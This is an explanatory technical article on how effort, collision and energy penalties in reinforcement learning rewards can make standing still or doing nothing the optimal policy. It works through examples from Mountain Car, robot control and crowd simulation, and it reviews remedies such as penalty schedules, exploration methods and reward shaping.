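# How effort, contact and collision penalties teach agents to do nothing

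## What a do-nothing optimum is and how penalties create one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action, and the environment gives back a new state and a number, the reward. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over one attempt at the task (an episode), and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. The agent adds some randomness, called exploration noise, to its actions, and the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to high returns more likely and the others less likely.

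Most algorithms also use a discount factor, a number γ just below 1 that reduces each reward more the further away it is. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its original value. Discounting matters in any task where moving brings a penalty now and a reward later. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues, 2023) shows that discounting alone can make standing still the best policy for a simulated pedestrian.

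For a standard agent, doing nothing is an action like any other. In a video game with fifteen possible actions, it is one of the fifteen, and choosing it takes as much computation as choosing to jump. Trained agents often jitter because training doesn't favor a steady controller over a jittery one that earns the same score.

*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) notes that a robot can damage itself if its jerk, the rate at which its acceleration changes, is too high. So designers subtract penalties from the reward for doing the task. Each penalty is a measured quantity, such as energy use, jerk, contact force or collisions, multiplied by a weight. *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* (2021) adds a penalty for disturbing nearby objects. An agent can usually avoid nearly all of these penalties by doing nothing. *Controlling the Solo12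 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a four-legged robot may learn to ignore its commanded speed and stand still, because standing still keeps several penalties low at once.

### The break-even comparison

The do-nothing policy takes zero action, stands still or stays parked whatever it observes. Its total reward over an episode is the idle return. This is often zero, and it is negative if the designer charges for time. An agent that acts can expect, roughly,

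return of acting = p(success) × goal reward − p(collision) × collision penalty − effort

and the question is whether this beats the idle return.

This example assumes a goal reward of 10, an idle return of 0 and, for now, no collisions. The table shows the expected return for agents of different skill when the effort penalty per attempt is 3 and when it is 12.

| Policy | Effort cost 3 | Effort cost 12 |
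|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Beginner, succeeds 10% of the time | −2 | −11 |
| Competent, succeeds 90% of the time | +6 | −3 |
| Never fails | +7 | −2 |

With effort at 3, the break-even success rate is 30%, so a beginner loses by trying and a competent agent gains. If every small change from doing nothing lowers the return, a learner that improves by small steps keeps doing nothing even though a better policy exists. Doing nothing is then a local do-nothing optimum. Whether this happens depends on the task, because the two returns of −2 and +6 don't rule out a gentler route, such as a partial attempt that takes very little effort. With effort at 12, even a perfect agent ends up at −2. Doing nothing then scores higher than every other policy under the reward as written, which makes it a global do-nothing optimum.

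Collision penalties work a little differently from effort penalties. Suppose every attempt ends in either success or a collision, the effort penalty is 3 again, and the collision penalty is C. The break-even success rate is then (3 + C)/(10 + C), which is 77% when C is 20 and 94% when C is 100, but never reaches 100%. The effort penalty applies to every attempt, so if it is high enough, even perfect play scores worse than doing nothing. A collision penalty has that effect only if some risk of collision remains however skilled the agent becomes. Large collision penalties therefore tend to create local traps that are very hard to escape, because the agent has to be nearly competent before acting scores better than doing nothing.

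Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, use the same comparison as a check on published reward functions. They take three drives: one that succeeds, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking place. Writing G for the return of each, they solve

G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

for p, the success rate at which the reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked. It takes a few minutes with pen and paper, and no training run.

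### Why small steps don't help

The toy example treats an attempt as all or nothing, but many controllers output a continuous quantity, such as a force or a speed, and could in principle move away from zero gradually. Whether a small move increases the total reward depends on the shape of the task reward. In *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a small model to show why. In the model's simplest version, the agent picks a single number u, incurs an effort penalty of (α/2)u², and earns a task reward of size g for landing near a target u_R.

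Suppose first that the task reward is dense, rising along a parabola with every step towards the target. The return then has a single peak, at u = g/(α + g) × u_R. The effort cost makes the agent undershoot (when g is three times α, it goes three quarters of the way), but does not create a trap by itself.

Now make the task reward sparse, a narrow bell curve around the target with next to nothing outside it:

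G(u) = −(α/2)u² + g√(κ/2π) · exp(−(κ/2)(u − u_R)²)

The width of the bell is 1/√κ. For example, with α = 1, g = 10, the target at 3 and a width of one half, the return is 0 at rest, falls to about −1.2 a little past the halfway point, and climbs to about +3.5 at the target. Doing nothing is then a local optimum, separated from the target by a region of lower return. If g is halved to 5, the best return near the target is about −0.2, so doing nothing becomes the global optimum.

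Vastola and colleagues train an agent in the same model with REINFORCE, an early and simple algorithm that shifts the policy towards actions in proportion to the return that followed. Averaged over exploration noise, the update to the agent's typical action has two terms. One pushes the action towards zero, in proportion to its distance from zero. The other pushes it towards the target, but weakens rapidly with distance from the target. Without an effort penalty, only the push towards the target remains. It always points the right way, so sparse reward only slows learning, though learning time grows exponentially once the starting point lies well outside the target's reach. With an effort penalty, the push towards zero is stronger wherever the push towards the target is weak, and the agent settles near zero action. Vastola and colleagues call this "quitting".

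### Which remedies work on which optimum

If the trap is local, the designer can keep the final reward and change the training. More exploration noise, or better-directed noise, makes the agent more likely to reach the goal by chance before it stops trying. The designer can also use a penalty schedule, which starts the penalty weights low and raises them during training. While the effort penalty is zero, the beginner in the table earns +1 by trying, so practice is rewarded from the start.

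Freitag and colleagues tested a schedule of this kind on four simulated robot-arm tasks. Their reward is (1 − w) times the task reward plus w times a behaviour term that covers jerk, effort and smoothness. Agents that trained on the full reward from the start, at w = 0.25, succeeded 62.1% of the time. Agents that learned the task alone before w was raised to 0.25 succeeded 97.6% of the time. Both groups finished training on the same reward, so the difference must come from the schedule. This is good evidence that training on the full reward from the start can leave agents stuck in some kind of local optimum.

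At w = 0.75, both groups ended near 0% success. The scheduled agents had trained on the task reward alone before the penalties were added, so a failure to explore probably doesn't explain their result. It seems more likely that the penalties outweighed the reward for doing the task, though a low success rate doesn't prove that the arms were standing still.

This is what one would expect if doing nothing is the global optimum, which only a change to the reward can remove. A schedule ends at the full penalty weights, and if idling has the highest return at those weights, further training will tend to undo what the agent learned. In the illustration above with g = 5, however, the target is still a small local peak, so an agent that a schedule had brought there might stay. But it would stay because the optimiser was stuck at a return below that of idling, and improving the optimiser could lose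 the behaviour.

The limiting case is a penalty with no task reward. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) train language-model agents on chores such as system administration and customer service, and penalise rule violations like acting before checking a precondition. When they removed the reward for finishing the job and kept the penalty, task success fell to zero in every training run. They call this the inaction trap. On a benchmark of shell commands, by contrast, penalising specific destructive commands while also rewarding completion cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, and productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. Task success was low with or without the penalty, so this is weak evidence about competence, but the agents did not become passive. Li and Shi advise designers to penalise particular bad actions and never a lack of progress, because the easiest way for an agent to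 avoid unproductive steps is to do nothing.

A designer can lower the return from idling by penalizing time as well as action. Suppose the effort penalty is again 12, and the time penalty comes to 8 over a full episode but only 2 for an agent that reaches the goal early. Idling now scores −8 and the competent agent scores −5.6, so doing nothing is no longer the global optimum. It is still a local one, because the beginner scores −18.4 and would do much better by idling. The designer therefore still has to solve the exploration problem.

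Penalizing every time step can also speed up learning where there is no trap. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) found that an agent on a chain of 60 states learned faster with this penalty than with only a reward at the goal. However, the agent could only move left or right, so it had no action without a penalty.

### Additions that leave the best policy alone

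Designers also add bonuses to guide a learner towards a distant goal. This is called reward shaping, and it can accidentally change the best policy. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent rode a simulated bicycle. The experimenters rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each step carries a penalty of 1 and each step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back therefore give a total reward of +1, and the agent can repeat them forever.

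Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential; minus the distance to the goal would do. For each move from s to s′, add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Ignoring the discount, whatever the agent gains by moving closer it pays back by moving away. In Klassen's example the step forward and back now nets −2, exactly what it cost before anyone added a bonus.

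The proof uses the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action under the best policy equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the same equation for the shaped reward. So shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), which leaves the ranking of the actions and the best policy unchanged.

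An action penalty generally lacks this form. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a test for the undiscounted case: the additions around any loop of states must sum to zero. A robot arm that reaches out and comes back completes a loop and is penalized twice, while an arm that stays put also ends where it began but receives no penalty. No choice of Φ can produce both totals. Ng and colleagues show that any addition outside the potential form may change the best policy, unless one assumes more about the environment. In the table, acting remained the best policy with an effort penalty of 3 but not with a penalty of 12.

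The theorem also limits how much shaping can help an idle agent. A potential that rises towards the goal rewards the agent for progress before it ever succeeds, which can lead it through the lower-return policies around a local optimum. But if doing nothing is already the global optimum, adding the potential won't change that.

### When the penalty is part of the goal

Idling isn't always a mistake. Knox and colleagues distinguish between parts of a reward that measure outcomes people care about, such as fuel use and collisions, and parts that only hint at how to behave, such as a bonus for keeping to the centre of the lane. The designer can shrink, schedule or drop a smoothness penalty if it is only a training aid. But if energy costs the owner money, the penalty for using it belongs in the reward at its true price, and a delivery robot that stays in its dock because the errand isn't worth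 the electricity has made no error. Human drivers sometimes decide not to set out in severe weather for much the same reason.

It is often unclear which parts of a published reward function are shaping and which are the true reward. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 used shaping. They examined eight of these closely and found that none explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward. In such cases, a parked car's return does not show whether training has failed, because it combines what the designer wants with what the designer thought would help the agent learn.

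## A toy car that learns not to push

Continuous Mountain Car is a small simulated task in which an effort penalty is often enough to teach an agent to do nothing. A car sits near the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag near the top of the hill on its right. The agent observes the car's position and velocity and picks an action a, the force on the car, between −1 (full force left) and 1 (full force right). Gymnasium is a widely used library of test environments, and Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous* documents the standard version. At each step,

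new velocity = velocity + 0.0015 × force − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)

The last term is the pull of gravity along the slope. This pull reaches 0.0025 where the hill is steepest, while the engine adds at most 0.0015, so the car can't drive straight up. If it starts at rest at the bottom and pushes right at full force, it stalls about halfway to the flag. It has to build momentum by rocking back and forth across the valley, sometimes driving away from the flag.

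Reaching the flag earns 100 points and ends the episode. Otherwise, the episode ends after 999 steps. Each step carries an effort penalty of 0.1a², but there is no penalty for time, so a car that never pushes gets a return of 0.

### A small loss before a large gain

The estimates from here to the table on exploration noise are original calculations from Gymnasium's formulas, not published results.

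An agent that pushes with a uniformly random force loses about 0.033 points per step, because the average of a² is 1/3, and about 33 points over a full episode. With a prize of 100, it must reach the flag in slightly under a third of episodes to match the return from doing nothing (slightly under because a successful episode ends early). But pushes in random directions mostly cancel, and after 999 steps the car has gained, on average, only about 23% of the energy that the climb requires. That average is too low for the car to succeed in a third of episodes, and the true rate is probably much lower.

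Doing nothing is still far from the best policy. Even full force at every step loses at most 99.9 points, so any policy that always reaches the flag scores above zero. A gentle policy that always pushes in the direction the car is already moving, with a constant force f, can do much better. A wall at the left edge of the track limits how much momentum the car can bring to its final run, so f has to be at least about 0.18 to reach the flag. At f = 0.1 the car never gets there and the return is −1. Just below the threshold the return is about −3. At f = 0.2 the car reaches the flag after about 400 steps, and the return jumps to about +98.

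The do-nothing policy is therefore a shallow local optimum. Along this route, an agent would lose about 3 points before gaining almost 100. *GEP-PG* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) describes the same landscape as a cliff, because the best policy uses the smallest accelerations that reach the goal, and anything weaker loses the entire reward for getting there.

### Why the trap forms early

Until the car first reaches the flag, every reward in the agent's data is −0.1a², so the best policy according to that data is to apply zero force everywhere. If the agent updates its policy before then, it learns to push less. This makes the car even less likely to reach the flag, so the next batch of data also contains only penalties. Colas and colleagues conclude that learning succeeds only if the car reaches the flag soon enough for the prize to outweigh the tendency to stop accelerating.

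The decline quickly reinforces itself. When pushes are random and independent, the energy they add to the car is proportional to the average of a², as is the penalty. Halving the size of the pushes therefore cuts both the penalty and the energy the car gains before time runs out to a quarter. A penalty schedule that starts at zero would remove this early pressure to idle.

Discounting can also make a late first success score lower than idling. At γ = 0.99, reaching the flag after 340 steps is worth about 3.3 points at the start of the episode, and the discounted penalties for random pushing up to that point total about 3.2. If the first success takes longer, the episode's discounted return is below that of idling, although its undiscounted return is close to +90.

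### The penalty also falls on exploration noise

Many algorithms draw each action from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and train both numbers. The mean is the agent's typical action, and σ is the size of its exploration noise. The expected penalty per step is

E[0.1a²] = 0.1(μ² + σ²)

so noise costs as much as deliberate pushing. The penalty rises with σ at a rate of 0.2σ. As long as no prize offsets this, training lowers σ along with μ, and the agent loses the randomness it needs to find the flag.

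This formula assumes that the simulator penalizes the action the agent chose, before any clipping. Gymnasium clips the force to the range from −1 to 1 but states the penalty in terms of the action. On a literal reading, an action of 2 moves the car no more than an action of 1 but incurs four times the penalty. If a simulator penalizes the clipped force instead, the penalty due to noise levels off at 0.1 per step as the noise grows.

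Designers often add an entropy bonus, which is a reward for randomness. The entropy of a normal distribution is ln σ plus a constant, so a bonus with weight β pushes σ upwards with strength β/σ. Before the first success, this push and the penalty balance where β/σ = 0.2σ, which gives

σ = √(5β)

The table shows how much energy different amounts of noise use and how much they help. It assumes μ = 0, and the energy figures are rough because they leave out the wall.

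| Noise σ | Effort penalty over 999 steps | Average energy gained, as a share of the climb | Entropy weight β that holds σ there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 | 4% | 0.0125 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 16% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 100 | 35% | 0.2 |

The bonus keeps σ from shrinking to zero but doesn't move μ away from zero, so the car only jitters until it finds the flag. The bonus still applies after the agent has learned to climb. At β = 0.05, it encourages a level of jitter that loses 0.025 points per step, so the designer may want to lower β later in training.

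How large β needs to be also depends on how the algorithm scales its learning signal. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a popular algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Many PPO implementations also rescale each batch so that the differences between good and bad actions have a standard size. Before the first success, most of the real differences within a batch are differences in effort, so rescaling can magnify even a small penalty.

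In *Goal Achievement Guided Exploitation*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked σ while they trained simulated robots on five difficult tasks, including a humanoid on a tightrope and a robot dog on a balance beam. With PPO's default settings, σ fell quickly early in training, while the agents improved their scores through rewards for behavior such as saving energy and staying upright. The dog learned to steady itself on the beam and then stopped exploring, although its task was to move forward.

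An entropy bonus was an unreliable fix. In a version of the tightrope task where the agent chose among 11 fixed levels for each joint, Yan and colleagues tried two bonus weights that had done well in tuning. With a weight of about 0.005, three of five runs ended with the humanoid standing still and saving energy. With a weight of about 0.014, all five learned to move, but they moved unstably and wastefully and earned less reward than the runs at the lower weight. Yan and colleagues also saw σ rise again late in training on two of the tasks with continuous actions. They suggest that the agents were collecting the bonus by adding noise to joints that hardly affected the outcome.

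### What learners do on the car task

Much of the experimental work on the car uses Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), which trains two neural networks. The critic estimates the return that follows from an action in a given state. The actor outputs a single action, and training shifts that action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Both networks learn from a replay buffer, a store of past steps. The designer sets the exploration noise separately, so the effort penalty can't shrink it, but the penalty still pulls the actor's own output towards zero.

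In *Actor-critic versus direct policy search*, an early comparison of DDPG and CMA-ES, de Froissard de Broissia and Sigaud (2016) used the same prize, penalty and time limit as Gymnasium's version. They point out that the penalty makes not moving a strong local optimum, and they used it to test exploration. CMA-ES has no critic. It samples a population of controllers with randomly varied parameters, runs each on the task, and moves the population towards the ones that scored well. Averaged over ten runs, DDPG needed fewer steps than CMA-ES and varied less from run to run. CMA-ES's best controller scored slightly higher than DDPG's, but the difference did not seem significant.

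In that experiment the trap evidently didn't stop DDPG, but Colas and colleagues got a very different result two years later. They ran 1,000 trials of each method and counted the steps until the car first reached the flag. When they added noise to DDPG's actions, the car got there within 50,000 steps in only 22% of trials. When they added the noise to the actor network's parameters instead, it did so in 42%. The 2016 and 2018 DDPG set-ups differ in many ways. For example, the 2016 actor had 51 parameters rather than over 4,000, and its learning rate was 100 times higher. Neither paper identifies which difference mattered, but together they show that the reward function alone doesn't determine whether DDPG gets stuck.

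Colas and colleagues then tested exploration that ignores the reward. Their Goal Exploration Process (GEP) starts with five episodes under random policies and records each one's range of positions, furthest position and energy spent. It then picks a random outcome as a target, takes the stored policy that came closest to it, changes that policy's parameters slightly and tries again. GEP reached the flag after about 3,800 steps on average, often during the initial random episodes. This is strong evidence that the flag isn't hard to find. The learner fails because it responds to the penalties before it has received the reward for reaching the flag.

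Random policies probably do better than random actions because a policy applies one rule for a whole episode, so its pushes can reinforce each other. This may also explain why parameter noise worked better than action noise. In a separate test with 20 runs per method, DDPG did better when the action noise started high and fell to zero than when it stayed constant.

The full method, GEP-PG, runs GEP for 50 episodes, loads the results into DDPG's replay buffer and then trains DDPG. On the car, GEP-PG did only slightly better than plain DDPG and worse than GEP alone. GEP stores the policies it has tried, so it can't lose a good one. Most runs of plain DDPG with constant action noise never found the flag, and learning was unstable in the runs that did.

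The combination did much better on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. GEP alone scored about 2,100, the better version of DDPG about 5,000 and the better version of GEP-PG about 5,700. Exploring first helped, but the runner still needed a gradient-based learner to refine what exploration had found. The runner also has a penalty of 0.1 times the squared action, but earns reward for speed at every step. Removing DDPG's exploration noise made no statistically clear difference to its final score, which fits the idea that the effort penalty traps a learner mainly when the task reward is sparse.

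PPO got stuck more consistently. In *PC-PG*, Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020) ran three methods on the car with five random seeds each. Plain PPO quickly learned to do nothing and never escaped. PPO with Random Network Distillation (RND), which adds a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, solved the task with some seeds but not others. Their own method, PC-PG, found a good policy with every seed. It keeps a collection of earlier policies and gives a bonus for states the collection has rarely visited, so the agent does not have to rediscover places earlier policies already reached.

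Another test by Agarwal and colleagues shows the same difficulty without any physical effort. The agent chooses one of two chains of states, and each correct move along a chain carries a penalty of 1/H, where H is the chain's length. A wrong move has no penalty but leads to a dead end. One chain ends in a reward of 5 and the other in a reward of 2. Over 20 seeds, PPO always found the larger reward at length 2. It never did at lengths 5, 10 or 15, because it learned to avoid the penalties by taking the dead end. With RND, it succeeded in 40% to 55% of runs at the longer lengths. It often failed there because the agent reached the end of one chain, settled on it and never went back to explore the other. PC-PG succeeded in every run.

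A novelty bonus may help less with a more complicated body. In Yan and colleagues' robot tasks, RND slowed the decline in σ but did not solve the tasks, and it sometimes made results worse. They suspect that most unfamiliar states for such a robot are falls. The car's state is only a position and a velocity, so it has far fewer useless new states to visit.

### Staying stuck with good data

Exploration methods rely on the learner making use of success once it sees it. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The Problem with DDPG*, show that a DDPG agent can fail to do this. In their one-dimensional toy problem, actions range from −0.1 to 0.1, and even the smallest step to the left from the start earns the reward. The problem has a sparse reward and no effort penalty, so it doesn't show a penalty teaching idleness, but it isolates a fault in DDPG that could make such idleness permanent.

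DDPG with its usual noise solved this problem on 94% of 10,000 seeds. When Matheron and colleagues replaced that noise with a completely random action at 10% of steps, about 1% of runs still failed. In those runs the actor always moved right at full strength, even though the random actions kept finding the reward and the replay buffer contained it. Finding the reward early mattered, since every run that found it within 50 steps succeeded, compared with 87% of those that had not found it after 1,600 steps.

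The failure starts before the agent finds any reward, when training makes the actor's output drift, often to one extreme. The critic then learns the value of taking an action once and following the current actor afterwards. If the actor always moves right, this value is positive for actions that reach the reward immediately and zero for all others, so the critic's estimate is flat around the actor's choice. DDPG updates the actor using only the critic's slope at that choice. The slope is zero, so the actor stays where it is and the critic has nothing new to learn.

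Even when Matheron and colleagues had a perfect policy collect all the data after 20,000 steps, the stuck runs did not recover. Only about 1% of runs failed, although the actor drifted the wrong way in about half, because a neural network rarely produces a perfectly flat estimate and the remaining slope often leads the actor back. Two changes removed the failures: sampling 100 actions and moving the actor towards the one the critic rated best, and switching to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which trains a stochastic policy with an entropy bonus.

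An effort penalty would probably make this deadlock worse, though Matheron and colleagues did not test one. Suppose the car's actor has settled on zero force. Pushing once with force a from the valley floor and then idling never reaches the flag, so the correct value of that push is −0.1a², however many successful climbs the replay buffer holds. In the toy problem, the critic's estimate is flat around the actor's choice. Here it would have a small peak at zero force, and training would move any other output back towards zero. This may partly explain why GEP's successful episodes helped DDPG so little on the car.

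### Hints about how to push

A designer who knows the solution can build a hint into the reward. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, tested this on the car with advantage actor-critic (A2C), an algorithm that trains a stochastic policy with the help of a critic. In every run, the car ended up either reaching the flag or sitting still at the bottom of the valley. Without a hint, it learned to reach the flag in one run in ten.

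They first tried potential-based shaping, the kind of bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged, with a potential that rose as the car moved right. Two runs in ten succeeded, too small an improvement to mean much. Xiao and colleagues explain that the car has to back away from the flag to gain momentum, which this potential discourages.

Potential-based advice lets the potential depend on the action as well as the state. Xiao and colleagues set it to 1 when the car pushed in the direction of its motion and to 0 otherwise, which includes not pushing at all. There are two ways to turn this into a bonus:

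look-ahead: F = γφ(next state, next action) − φ(state, action)

look-back: F = φ(state, action) − φ(previous state, previous action)/γ

Four of the ten runs succeeded with look-ahead advice, and all ten succeeded with look-back advice. Xiao and colleagues suggest that look-back advice works better because it doesn't depend on an estimate of an action the agent hasn't taken yet.

The hint nearly gives away the answer, since the car builds momentum by pushing in the direction it is already moving. The experiment is good evidence that the right advice can get an agent out of the trap, but it is less useful to a designer who doesn't already know what a good policy looks like. The paper also gives the effort penalty as a², without the standard task's factor of 0.1. If the experiments used this larger penalty, the trap was considerably harder to escape.

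### Optimism as the action cost rises

Random noise incurs the effort penalty whether or not it leads to reward. Optimistic methods exert effort only where a large reward is still plausible. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) tests this on a pendulum that starts hanging down, with a sparse reward for swinging it up. The agents fit a statistical model of how the pendulum moves and plan with it.

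Early in training, many models fit the data, and a greedy planner maximises the average return across them. With no action penalty, greedy planning solved the task. As the penalty rose, the average benefit of attempting a swing became small compared with the certain penalty, and the planner applied no force at all. The pendulum hung still, so the planner collected no data from the positions that gave a reward.

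The optimistic method, H-UCRL, gives the planner a second, imaginary control. At each planned step,

next state = predicted state + β × uncertainty × η

where β here sets how wide a range of outcomes counts as plausible, and the planner may choose η anywhere between −1 and 1 at no cost. The planner can therefore assume the most favorable outcome that the data still allow. If some plausible model makes the swing worthwhile, the agent tries it, and the result narrows the uncertainty. H-UCRL kept solving the task reliably at the higher penalties, with three different kinds of model.

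This is the most direct evidence that better exploration can counter a rising effort penalty, but the planner had an advantage over the car's learners because, in Curi and colleagues' basic set-up, the agent knows the reward function and can plan for the prize before ever reaching it. Optimism also shouldn't help when doing nothing is the global optimum. As data accumulate, the plausible models converge on the truth, and the planner would go back to applying no force.

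An agent's uncertainty can also disappear too soon. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) describes further tests on this pendulum, all at a single action cost. The agents estimated their uncertainty from how much an ensemble of models disagreed. Larger ensembles usually did better, but in some cases they did worse. The paper suggests that when most members reach similar values early, the agent can settle on a poor policy.

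MaxInfoRL, a 2025 method by Sukhija and colleagues, rewards the agent for actions that help it learn how the environment works. Yan and colleagues compared a version of it with SAC on 12 simulated humanoid tasks and found that the two performed about equally well after tuning. Both reduced σ quickly at the start and then kept it roughly constant. Yan and colleagues did not vary the action penalty in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether seeking information helps as the penalty increases.

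They did vary the penalty for their own method, GAGE, which sets a floor under the exploration noise:

σ ≥ σ₀(1 − g)

Here g is the share of the maximum task reward that the agent currently earns, and σ₀ is the floor when it earns none. An agent that saves energy without doing the task has a g near zero, so σ can't fall far. The designer excludes effort and other auxiliary terms from g because otherwise the agent could lower the floor by saving energy.

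Yan and colleagues trained GAGE and a tuned version of PPO on their five robot tasks at action-penalty weights from 0.005 to 0.08, and compared their returns, excluding the action penalty. PPO was very sensitive to the weight. On a task where a humanoid dribbles a ball, PPO's average return at 0.01 was about nine times its return at 0.04. GAGE's returns held up on every task at weights up to 0.04. At 0.08, both methods struggled on dribbling and on the balance beam. The floor maintains the noise but doesn't reduce the penalty for acting, and at that weight the penalty may simply outweigh the rewards the robots can get. A test that started from an already competent policy would help show whether this is the reason or the agents still failed to explore.

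## Simulated pedestrians that save energy by standing still

Games and evacuation studies need crowds of virtual people who walk to their destinations without bumping into each other. Reinforcement learning can train such a crowd, but the designer has to score ordinary walking with a single number. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual approach, a weighted sum that adds points for arriving and for getting closer, and subtracts them for collisions, lost time and walking at an uncomfortable speed. The paper's version has six adjustable numbers, most of which affect the speed the agents settle on.

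Energy use is a less arbitrary measure. Earlier research on pedestrians suggests that people avoiding a collision tend to choose the path that takes the least energy. In their 2023 paper, Kwiatkowski and colleagues made energy the reward itself. An agent moving at speed v (in metres per second) uses

e_s + e_w v²

joules per second for each kilogram of body mass, and its reward is minus that amount. For a typical person, e_s is 2.23 and e_w is 1.26.

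Dividing by v gives the energy per metre, e_s/v + e_w v. Faster walkers spend less time on each metre but use more energy per second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best speed and the energy per metre at that speed:

v* = √(e_s/e_w) ≈ 1.33 m/s

energy per metre = 2√(e_s e_w) ≈ 3.35 J/kg

This is close to how fast people walk, which makes the formula attractive as a reward. At the best speed, e_w v² equals e_s, so walking uses twice as much energy per second as standing.

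The formula contains no bonus for arriving. An agent gains by reaching its goal only because the charges then stop.

### A ten-metre walk

In this example, an agent has 20 seconds to walk 10 metres to its goal and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. The figures for this walk, here and below, are original calculations from the energy formula, not published results. They assume a straight path, a constant speed and nobody in the way.

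Walking at 1.33 m/s takes 7.5 seconds and uses about 33.5 units of energy. Standing for the full 20 seconds uses 44.6, so the idle return is −44.6 and walking is better by about 11. Walking uses 16.8 more than standing would over the same 7.5 seconds, but it avoids the 27.8 that the agent would have used by standing for the remaining 12.5 seconds.

But untrained agents don't walk straight to the goal. One that wanders at 1.33 m/s until time runs out uses 89.2, twice as much energy as an agent that stands still. If every attempt is either a direct walk or a full episode of wandering, moving uses less energy on average than standing only when more than 80% of attempts are direct walks.

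A longer time limit lowers the success rate at which walking breaks even with standing still, but never below 50%. With a limit of T and a walking time of t, the break-even rate is T/(2(T − t)). This approaches 50% as T grows, because wandering always uses twice as much energy as standing for the same time.

Moving slowly towards the goal also uses more energy than standing still. Below 0.5 m/s, an agent can't cover 10 metres in the 20-second episode, so it spends energy on moving without ending the episode sooner. Total energy use rises from 44.6 at rest to 50.9 at 0.5 m/s, and only speeds above about 0.6 m/s use less than standing. Standing still is therefore a local optimum, and the agent can settle into it before it has ever reached the goal, as the toy car does. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had already pointed out this trap in 2022, when they considered energy as a possible reward.

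### Time limits that favour standing

The ten-metre walk has a comfortable time limit. Without discounting, walking beats standing only if

2√(e_s e_w) × distance < e_s × time limit

Since the distance is v* times the walking time, walking has the lower penalty only if the time limit is more than twice the walking time. For 10 metres, that means more than 15 seconds. With a limit of 12 seconds, the agent has ample time to arrive, but the penalty is 33.5 for walking and only 26.8 for standing. This is a global do-nothing optimum, so even a perfectly skilled agent would stand still.

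The 2022 experiments showed that an energy score can be misleading under a short time limit. The agents trained on the usual weighted sum, and the researchers used energy only to compare results. In a scenario where two groups had to cross at a right angle, some set-ups commonly produced one group that walked efficiently and another that never moved. The energy score was very good even though the success rate levelled off at 50%. In one comparison, the crowd with the best energy score had mostly stopped moving because of a very large collision penalty.

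The rule about time limits explains this. The corridors in that scenario were 20 metres long. The paper's simplified model of a single walker has a limit of 200 steps, or 16.7 seconds. If the same limit applied to the crowds, energy use would be about 67 for walking the full length and about 37 for standing still.

### Discounting makes delay look cheap

Lengthening the time limit doesn't solve the problem if the algorithm also discounts. For a constant cost per step over N steps, the discounted total is

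cost per step × (1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, the total discounted penalty is about 23.6 for walking the 10 metres at 1.33 m/s and about 19.3 for standing still, so the agent does better by standing still. Walking adds 11.8 to the total during the first 7.5 seconds and saves only 7.5 after that, because the penalties it avoids for standing come later and are discounted more.

No other constant speed beats standing either.

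| Speed (m/s) | Arrives within 20 s | Cost without discounting | Cost at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 44.6 | 19.3 |
| 0.25 | no | 46.2 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | just | 50.9 | 22.0 |
| 0.73 | yes | 39.7 | 21.7 |
| 1.0 | yes | 34.9 | 22.1 |
| 1.33 | yes | 33.5 | 23.6 |
| 2.0 | yes | 36.4 | 28.7 |

Among the speeds that reach the goal, about 0.73 m/s, a little over half the natural pace, minimises discounted energy use at γ = 0.99. Discounting favours slower walking here because energy used later counts for less. It has the opposite effect when agents are rewarded for arriving, because a later reward also counts for less. In the 2022 paper's model of the usual weighted sum, with a squared penalty for deviating from 1.33 m/s, the best speed at γ = 0.99 rises to 1.39 m/s.

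A discount factor (γ) of 0.99 applies at every step, so with ten steps a second it halves the weight of a cost every 6.9 seconds, which is less time than the walk takes. At that step rate, γ has to be above about 0.994 before any constant walking speed beats standing. With one-second steps, walking would be the better choice even at 0.99.

Removing the time limit barely changes the result. At γ = 0.99, standing forever incurs a total penalty of 22.3, because the discounted penalties add up to a finite sum. Walking 10 metres at 0.73 m/s incurs a penalty of 21.7, so walking is now slightly better. For distances over about 10.7 metres, standing forever incurs a smaller penalty than walking at any constant speed. In 2022, Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggested remedies including a longer limit, a γ of 1, another form of discounting and a curriculum in which the reward function changes during training.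 By this calculation, the longer limit would probably not be enough by itself.

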